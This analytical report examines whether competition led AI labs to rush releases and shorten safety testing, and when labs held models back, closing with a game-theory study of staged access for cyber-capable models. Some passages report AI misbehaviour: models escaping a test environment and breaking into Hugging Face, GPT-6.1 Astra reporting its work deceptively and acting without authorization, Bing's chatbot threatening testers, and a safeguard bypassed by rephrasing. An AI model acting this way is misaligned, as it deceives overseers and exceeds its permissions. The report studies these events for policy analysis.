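In 2022 OpenAI was developing a chat-based assistant, and at one point it considered launching it in March 2023 with its next model, GPT-4. In mid-November, employees heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Sam Altman told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. Reuters got this account from four people familiar with the matter, and its article also ran in Daily Sabah in June 2026 as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. The Atlantic had reported much the same story in November 2023, well before the two companies were competing to sell shares to the public.

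GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited until then to release ChatGPT, the rumour brought the release forward by 15 weeks, by far the largest change among the cases here.

The rumour was true but misleading. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but was keeping it from the public while it did safety research. It launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4, so if OpenAI had waited, the two chatbots might have come out together, though ChatGPT's success may have changed Anthropic's plans. As in the three-lab example, OpenAI's decision depended on what it expected its rival to do.

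Other accounts don't mention Anthropic. Forbes reported in February 2023 that OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT, as Willison (2025) recalls on his blog. The company reportedly shelved the chatbot in the autumn to concentrate on more specialized tools, then changed its mind when those tools failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion became popular. Team members also remember debating whether to wait for GPT-4, according to a Verge article copied by techyes (2024). These accounts are compatible with the Reuters one, because OpenAI may have had several reasons to revive the project and the rumour may have determined how fast it had to finish.

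People at OpenAI may not have thought being first was worth much. Greg Brockman, its president, told Forbes that nobody at the company was especially impressed by ChatGPT. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted in Willison (2023). It reached a million users within five days. If Altman's expectations were as low as his employees', the thought of Anthropic releasing a chatbot first must have bothered him more than the prospect of being first attracted him. But he may have been more hopeful than they were, and with only one rival, wanting to be first and wanting not to be last lead to the same decision.

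It is also unclear whether OpenAI skipped any tests. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't realize the launch had happened. But ChatGPT used a model that had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI was already selling similar models to developers. OpenAI therefore had much less to learn about this system than about a new one.

### Google and Microsoft in February 2023

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's success. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, describes what changed at Google, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees.

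Google scored each product in several categories to judge whether it was ready for release. That December, Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance, told her team that it might have to compromise. Products would still need 100% on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, the team might once have required 99%, but now 80 or 85% might be enough. The leaders also decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

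In February a Google employee posted a message, viewed by nearly 7,000 colleagues, asking the company not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had found that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Gennai disputed part of this, saying she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

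This is unusually good evidence that a rival's product led a company to lower its standards, but it's less clear how far the launch date moved. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an interview in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If he meant a few months after ChatGPT, the date barely moved, because that is when Bard opened to the public. If he meant a few months after Bard's actual launch, ChatGPT led Google to launch that much earlier. He added that the product still had many issues and wasn't good enough to carry Google's name, which suggests the second reading, but he was speaking more than two years later.

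Google announced its Bard chatbot on 6 February but had not yet released it beyond a group of testers. Microsoft was due to show its new Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, the next day. Bove's *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (2023) notes that Pichai had promised investors a release "very soon" the week before the announcement. Google held a second event on 8 February, where a presenter discovered that the phone for a demonstration was missing. Today's General Counsel's *Google Employees Call Rushed Announcement of Its Chat GTP Competitor* (2023) reports that staff called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal forum.

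So Google hurried in two ways. It had missed the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, and it lowered its standards to avoid being left behind. It also rushed to be the first to announce a chatbot that week, and beat Microsoft by a day. The rushed announcement caused more embarrassment than danger because it brought forward a press event rather than a product release.

Microsoft's motive was closer to wanting to be first. It had only a small share of the search market and a chance to put a chatbot in its search engine before Google did. Pollack Media recounts that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "the race starts today". The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had written to colleagues that the first company to start wins in the long run and that it would be a fatal error to worry about things that could be fixed later.

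Within days of the launch, testers got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to threaten them, and it told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model and limited each conversation to five questions. But there is no sign that Microsoft had planned to launch Bing later, so the case is evidence of its attitude to being first, but not that it brought the release forward.

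### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of its GPT-4o model in May 2024 was the company's first big chance to use its new Preparedness Framework, a set of tests for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That July, the Washington Post reported in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal that OpenAI rushed those tests through in a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. One of the article's three sources said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

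A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that he had seen in April that time would be short, so the team booked testers in several cities, rehearsed for weeks and warned the advisory group reviewing the results that it would have little time. He said a week was enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the process had been squeezed. Afterwards the team agreed not to do it that way again. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" and had held some features back for further safety work.

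The team had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution that would have kept a dangerous model from the public. It also shows how firm the launch date was, because OpenAI planned to keep it even if the newer version failed the tests.

Nobody in the Post's article says OpenAI chose the date because of a rival, but the timing suggests it did. OpenAI held its event on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that OpenAI's executives had wanted to go before the conference and draw attention away from Google. If that's right, OpenAI compressed its safety tests to hold its event a day before Google's. It wasn't at risk of being last, since GPT-4 and its updates were still among the best models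 available.

The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's full account of the model's risks and how the company tested for them, is dated 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

### Did DeepSeek change OpenAI's schedule?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at what DeepSeek said was a much lower cost, and a week later American technology shares fell sharply. In a post quoted by BGR, Altman called R1 impressive and said, "We will pull up some releases." OpenAI launched its o3-mini model on 31 January. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025), Wired reported that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1.

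This looks like a clear case because the person in charge said publicly at the time that he would move releases forward because of a competitor, and a release followed within days.

However, OpenAI had shown o3-mini in December and said it could be out by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman wrote that the final version was ready and would come out in about two weeks. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* set out these dates before the launch and predicted that OpenAI would meet them. The model came out on 31 January, exactly two weeks after Altman's statement. R1 may have kept the release from slipping into February, or moved it by a few days. It can't have shortened the outside safety tests, because Altman had already thanked the testers.

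DeepSeek may have had more effect on who could use o3-mini than on when it came out. On 23 January Altman said that free ChatGPT users would get the model too. Until then OpenAI had kept its reasoning models for paying customers, while DeepSeek's R1 was free. A lab whose model is nearly finished would naturally respond to a cheap rival by lowering its price, since it can do that in a day.

Altman wrote "some releases", so he may also have meant other products, such as the research assistant that OpenAI launched on 2 February. Without the original dates, we can't tell whether OpenAI brought them forward.

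### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given some staff and outside groups only days to test its new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. The newspaper cited eight people, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless". Both summaries link the shorter testing time to competition.

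OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. Another complaint was that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models, called checkpoints, and then released slightly different ones. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

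OpenAI released o3 five days after the report. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* notes that METR, which tested the model before its release, said it had "relatively little time" to do so. This statement is valuable because METR made it under its own name and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it needed OpenAI's permission to test the next model.

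It seems well established that the tests got shorter, but six months is a generous standard. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and OpenAI was then releasing one big model a year. In 2025 it launched five flagship models between 27 February and 11 December, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, testing each for six months would leave two or three finished models waiting at any moment, getting older while rivals launched theirs. Competition shortens a model's useful life, which can lead to shorter tests even if nobody decides to skip one.

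The testers may also not know why they had so little time. A company can set a tight deadline because of investors or habit, not only because of rivals.

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI came closer to naming rivals as a reason when it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that rival. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson pointed to this framework. The clause reflects what Choi and colleagues call the fear-of-missing-out incentive, since it applies only after a rival has released such a system.

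Some labs also released models before they had published anything about their safety:

| Model | Release | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google described the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need its own report.

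A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, because a lab can finish them before launch and write them up afterwards. That delay is a problem for outsiders who want to check the work, but not necessarily for users. The table also doesn't show which rival, if any, a lab was responding to. Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably the best model in the world when Google released it, so Google wasn't trying to avoid last place. If competition explains the late reports, it's probably because it keeps staff busy with the next launch.

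### GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it topped several rankings. Goldman reports that in his "code red" memo of 1 December, Altman moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would release a new model the following week and that the model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

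Tom Warren of The Verge reported that week, in an article copied by techyes, that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but had moved the launch forward to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. According to Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration*, Warren had also heard that the model was ready. OpenAI launched it on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

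OpenAI executives denied that Gemini 3 was the cause, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", and that the model had taken many months to build. Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that the model existed before the code red, since customers had been testing it for several weeks.

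Most of this is consistent with Warren's report, since a company can spend many months on a model, give it to customers in November and still move the launch from late December to the 11th. Only Simo's remark about the week itself conflicts with it. Warren's account seems more likely to be right. Although his sources were anonymous, they gave him nearly the right date before the launch, so they evidently knew the schedule. Simo knew it too, but she had a reason to make the company look calm.

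Even so, the change was small. The release moved up by 20 days if it was originally planned for December 31, and by less than two weeks if it was planned for just before Christmas. Some employees reportedly asked for a delay (aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a copy of a news report). According to the available accounts, they wanted time to improve the model. None of these accounts includes an allegation that OpenAI dropped a safety test.

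GPT-5.2 is the clearest example of a lab hurrying to avoid being last. Google had already released Gemini 3, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so OpenAI couldn't be first. It was about to end the year as the only one of the three labs without a new model that could match Gemini 3.

Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared. This fits the evidence that a lab loses little by being a few weeks late. It also means a lab can rush because it overestimates the harm from being late, just as OpenAI in 2022 expected Anthropic to launch a chatbot sooner than it did.

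### Do launches bunch more than chance allows?

Warren noted that OpenAI's planned release dates often shift because of technical problems, server shortages or rivals' announcements. If labs regularly moved their launches in response to rivals, launch dates should fall closer together than they would by chance. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters that people bet on OpenAI following every Anthropic release, and vice versa.

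The table lists the main models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched from January 2025 to February 2026, excluding small and cheap versions. It ends in February because labs have since made more use of staged access, and a model that reaches 50 companies in April and the public in June has no single release date.

| Date | Model | Days to the nearest launch by another lab |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 19 |
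| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 |
| 27 February | GPT-4.5 | 3 |
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| 16 April | o3 | 22 |
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 | 36 |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | 2 |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 |
| 12 November | GPT-5.1 | 6 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | 17 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
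| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |

Nine of the 16 launches, or 56%, came within seven days of a launch by another lab. If each lab had picked its dates at random over those 424 days, about 31% would have done so.

That difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the launches come in pairs and there are fewer independent events than the percentages suggest. It's better to count the pairs. There are 84 ways to match a launch by one lab with a launch by another, and each match has about a 3.5% chance of falling within seven days, so chance should produce about three close pairs. There were five. Under a Poisson distribution, the usual approximation for rare events, five or more would happen by chance about 18% of the time, which most researchers would not count as evidence of anything.

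The result also depends on which models are in the list. Adding o3-mini, which came out five days before Gemini 2.0 Pro, lowers the chance to 12%. Removing Claude Opus 4.1, a minor update, raises it to 26%.

The timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's launches looks more suspicious than that of the group as a whole. The two labs launched within three days of each other three times, in February 2025, August 2025 and February 2026. With random dates, that would happen only about 2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because testing enough pairs of labs and enough windows will produce a striking figure by chance. But the pattern matches what Angelopoulos described, and it happened again after the list ends, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

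That repeat is weaker evidence than it looks, because launches had become more frequent. If a lab's rivals make a combined 12 launches a year, 39% of the lab's own launches will fall within a week of a rival's by chance. The same caution applies to the flagship launches of November 2026, because the evidence that they were rushed is so far mostly their dates.

Even if the two labs do watch each other, a gap of two or three days is too short for a lab to have cut much testing in response. Warren had reported before Claude Opus 4.1 appeared that GPT-5 was due in August, so GPT-5 can't have been a hasty response to it. More likely, each lab has a finished model and a range of possible release days, and picks one that spoils the other's publicity. Competition would then explain which day a model comes out, but not whether the lab had finished testing it.

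The clusters miss the cases of real haste, GPT-5.2 and ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and ChatGPT came more than three months before Claude. Widening the window to 23 days wouldn't help, because about two thirds of OpenAI's launches would fall that close to a rival's by chance. Comparing planned release dates with actual ones would work better, but published research on frontier AI has so far modeled release dates more than it has measured them.

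### How strong is each case?

| Case | Did a rival change the timing? | Did testing suffer? | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Strong evidence | Unclear | To launch before Anthropic |
| Bard, 2023 | Strong for the decision to hurry, moderate for the date | Strong evidence of lower standards | Not to be left behind |
| Bing, 2023 | Weak | Weak | To be first in search |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Moderate | Strong evidence of squeezed tests | To launch before Google's conference |
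| o3-mini, January 2025 | Weak, despite Altman's post | No sign of it | Not to look beaten |
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Moderate | Strong | To keep up a fast pace |
| Late safety reports, 2025 | Weak | Weak | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Fairly strong, but OpenAI denies it | No sign of it | Not to be last |
| Launches close together | Weak | None | Publicity, perhaps |

The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT than for GPT-5.2 because two news organizations reported, years apart, the same rumour about Anthropic, and because a March launch had been under discussion. For GPT-5.2, there is one reporter's account of the original plan and a direct denial. GPT-4o would have a higher grade if anyone at OpenAI had confirmed that Google's conference determined the release date.

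Bard is the only case with good evidence both that a rival made the company hurry and that the company accepted more risk as a result. Google was also further behind than any other lab in the table, with no public chatbot. In December 2025, OpenAI had a good model on the market and a better one nearly ready, so it could catch up by releasing the better one earlier.

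## When have labs held a model back, and what did it cost them?

OpenAI could hurry GPT-5.2 because the model was nearly finished. Labs have held back other models at that stage, which is hard to explain if fear of being last always determines when they release a model.

| Model | Period of waiting | Length | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | 10 to 12 months | Safety research, and not wanting to speed up AI progress |
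| GPT-4 | August 2022 to March 2023 | 7 months | Testing and further training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April to June 2026 | 9 weeks | Its skill at finding security flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | August to September 2026 | A few weeks | Its skill at hacking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, replaced in November | 2 to 7 weeks | Deceptive reports and unauthorized actions |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Google launched Gemini 4 Argon instead | Never released | None |
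| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September to mid-October 2026 | 2 weeks | Further testing |

The strongest evidence against the theory that competitive pressure drives early deployment would be a lab that had a good model, could have sold it and still waited. Other delays are weaker evidence because a lab gives up little by waiting if its model is weak or it lacks the chips to serve more customers, and a lab under a government order has no choice.

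### Two long waits in 2022

Anthropic kept the first version of Claude private to use it for safety research and, according to its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, to avoid speeding up progress in AI. It began offering Claude to customers once the best public models had nearly caught up. This is the opposite of preemption, because Anthropic gave up the chance to release first and waited until others had released their models.

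This may have been the most damaging delay in this section. ChatGPT became the chatbot that people knew, and Anthropic had to build its business mainly by selling to companies and programmers. But an earlier Claude might not have matched ChatGPT's success, since Character.AI's chatbot came out before ChatGPT and had far less effect. The loss also wasn't permanent, since Anthropic's revenue had caught up with OpenAI's by 2026.

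Anthropic held back its chatbot, but this didn't prevent a race, because a rumour about the chatbot was enough to make OpenAI hurry. A lab that waits in private may therefore benefit little from waiting.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI then spent about seven months testing and improving the model before releasing it on 14 March 2023, although Microsoft's Bing had already been using a version of it for five weeks. No other lab released a comparable model in those months.

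GPT-4 still led for almost a year after its release. If Claude 3 Opus would have overtaken it on the same date regardless of when it was released, OpenAI gave up about seven of a possible 18 or 19 months in the lead. The loss was actually smaller, because the model wasn't ready for customers in August. OpenAI could wait and still lead because it was so far ahead, and it released ChatGPT in the meantime. A lab with a seven-week lead would lose all of it by waiting seven months.

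### Forty customers for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding security flaws for a general release. It invited around 40 organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, to use the model only for defensive cybersecurity work, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing. In early June it added about 150 organizations in fields such as power, water and health care, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class that the public could use.

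Anthropic's revenue grew faster while it was holding back its best model than it did afterward. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* gives about $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves roughly $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter, when the public couldn't use the model for ten of the 13 weeks.

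Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale. But customers could still buy other Claude models, and most had no better alternative. LeoDex reports that in June Anthropic expected competitors to have similar models in six to 12 months. A lab that believes it is that far ahead can wait nine weeks without much fear of coming last. This case therefore shows that a leading lab can delay a release, but it is weak evidence about what a mid-ranked lab would do.

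Safety may not have been the only reason for the restrictions. An article carried by TPI Media Group pointed out that inspiring awe at its technology is good for Anthropic's business and would make a stock-market listing more attractive. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. In its prospectus for investors, quoted by Financial Express, the company warned that a shortage could leave it unable to serve customers adequately. A lab short of computing power gives up less by limiting a new model to 40 organizations. Neither point shows that the stated reason was false, since the model did find serious flaws. By June the first Glasswing partners had identified more than 10,000 critical ones, according to LeoDex.

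The timing of the wider release may also have had a commercial reason. Fortune (2026) noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. LeoDex had reported the week before that Anthropic would release such a model once its safeguards were complete, so the timing could reflect both the planned share sale and the completion of the safeguards.

### When the government holds a model back

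Soon after Fable 5's release, a Commerce Department order in June 2026 cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, against the company's interests. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to give information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House.

Fortune suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. These were predictions, not measured losses. If they were right, the first lab to release a new class of model would bear losses that later labs could avoid by watching what happened to it, and this would make waiting more attractive to every lab that had not yet released one.

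Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, even though its best model was on sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to problems with how Fable retains customers' data, the unpopularity of three Opus models, the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and perhaps the season. Astra was on sale for less than four weeks of that quarter, so it can explain only part of the slowdown. Disappointing models probably hurt Anthropic more than the nine weeks of restraint had.

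### Why did OpenAI slow down Astra?

In August 2026 OpenAI halted work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its security requirements. It also slowed the release to add safety tests, after finding that the model might reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at this level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had recent reason to worry about this, because in July two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks over the summer.

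Astra reached the critical level, but OpenAI released it with limits. Selected organizations could use it from 3 September, and paying customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its most powerful cybersecurity features. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as high risk.

The delay somewhat damaged OpenAI's standing. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI's pace of releases had fallen behind its rivals'. But if Mowshowitz is right that Astra contributed to Anthropic's difficult quarter, the model took business from a competitor within weeks of its late release. The limits on hacking features probably lost OpenAI little business too, since most customers buy a model for other work.

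### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

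Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She described a trade-off in which a model that keeps strictly within its limits may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. Astra had become less prone to that kind of laziness but worse at staying within its limits.

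These safety problems are also product faults, because a company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts doesn't want false reports or unauthorized purchases. OpenAI was also under scrutiny because another of its models had accessed an Australian health database, and one more incident could have had legal consequences. It therefore had selfish reasons to wait. Even so, it held back a more capable model the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new ones. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

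OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but still launched other models. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as intelligent as Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. On 7 October it started rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT worldwide, and on 26 October it added a fast model, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale. OpenAI therefore lost only the added value of GPT-6.1 Astra over these products, which was much less than the value of having a new model at all.

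Rivals used the gap to bring out their own models. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to paying customers in mid-October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at 60% of the cost per task, though at introductory prices. So OpenAI's flagship no longer stood out from its competitors when its replacement should have been on sale.

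OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement and between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. The new model costs 20% less to use than GPT-6 Astra, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it scored 5.5% higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. OpenAI supplied these comparisons and could choose which tests to report, but they still make it hard to argue that the company had fallen behind.

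OpenAI launched Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. If OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Anthropic, it was still timing its next launch with a rival in mind just after shelving a model for safety.

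Investors don't seem to have abandoned OpenAI either. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had delayed its stock-market listing to 2027, but Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says this was because OpenAI wanted to see how investors receive Anthropic's.

### Google's missing model and its guarded one

Engadget reports that Google was supposed to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 but released Gemini 4 Argon instead. Google gave no reason, so the case can't count as an example of restraint. Gemini 3.5 Pro may have been too weak, or Argon may have been ready soon enough to make it pointless.

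Google announced Argon on 30 September for members of its Fairwind program, which vets organizations and lets only approved teams use the model. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* notes that Google set no date for a public release at that point. Two weeks later, after further testing, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Users of the free version still had to wait.

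Vetting users keeps a model away from people who might misuse it, but a $20 subscription doesn't. Limiting a model to subscribers therefore probably has more to do with money or scarce computing capacity.

A lab can also show that it is keeping up with competitors by announcing a model before most people can use it. Investors and researchers learned on 30 September that Google had a model to compare with OpenAI's best, while Google still had two more weeks for testing. If labs that fear being last are partly worried about appearing to be behind, a restricted launch relieves that concern at little risk to the public.

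### What is a month of sales worth?

None of these labs has published what a delay cost it, but Anthropic's prospectus gives an idea of how much revenue depends on new models. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter. That is about $3 billion a month if the quarter was the second of 2026, or $4.5 billion if it was the third.

A month's delay would cost far less than that, because most customers would keep paying for an older Claude model. If a tenth of the spending went to a rival for that month, Anthropic would lose $300 million to $450 million in sales, plus whatever the customers who didn't come back would have spent later. Those lost sales would be less than 3% of its revenue for the quarter. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take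 them.

Valuations can move by much more. In October, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within about a week, after the company shared some financial details with them. Technology shares were falling worldwide at the time, and growth had slowed in a quarter when Anthropic was selling its best model, so the cut wasn't a penalty for holding a model back. But it shows why a lab about to sell shares would dread a delay that made a single quarter look slow.

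### Giving defenders a head start

Staged access is a middle course between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. *The Oracle's Gambit*, a July 2026 paper, uses a three-player game to work out when a lab should choose staged access for a model that can both find and repair security flaws. The lab moves first and decides how many weeks the defender will have the model before the attacker gets it. The lab can also release the model to both at once, or to neither. The defender and the attacker then race over the same flaws.

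Each side makes one attempt a week at its next step, and each attempt succeeds with a certain probability. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take nine weeks to install it. A step with a success rate of 25% takes four weeks on average. The paper's estimated rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview imply these average times for a single flaw:

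| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until the exploit is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

When both sides move to the better model, both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has the better model, the patch usually ships first. (The attacker can then study the patch to work out where the flaw was, which is why quick installation matters too.)

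In the full model, when attackers and defenders both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, attacks become more frequent and the defender is hardly better off. Giving the defender Mythos Preview first reduces both the damage and the number of attacks. Project Glasswing provides some support for this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws before the public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

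Nobody has measured weekly success rates like these, so the paper uses a language model's estimates. GPT-5.1 played five experts: a defensive specialist, a reverse engineer of malware, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, it estimated the rates for five models from the same benchmark results and developers' reports. For each step from one model to the next, the paper then drew 150 random sets of rates from the spread of these estimates. A head start was best for the lab in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview.

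The 80 to 95% range measures how well the conclusion holds up when the rates change and the rest of the model stays fixed, not the probability that staged access is right in reality. One model played all five roles, so the roles share its mistakes, and their disagreement probably understates how uncertain the rates are.

The result depends heavily on the fixed assumption that the lab counts the defender's losses as if they were its own. If a week of attacks on an unprotected flaw does 1 unit of damage, the lab loses 0.05 units for each week of delay. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is then 24 weeks, which saves the defender 3.48 units while the lab loses 1.2 from the delay. But a lab that felt only a third of the damage would gain 1.16 units from the same head start, slightly less than it lost, and would choose a shorter one or none.

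The delay cost is also an assumption, so the paper tries a range of values. It finds that some head start is best at every value, but that the best length gets shorter as the delay cost rises. With a single flaw, the median head start is 12 weeks, and most draws give between nine and 15. Anthropic's nine weeks are at the bottom of that range. The comparison is rough, because real software has far more than two flaws and the public got a version with more safeguards.

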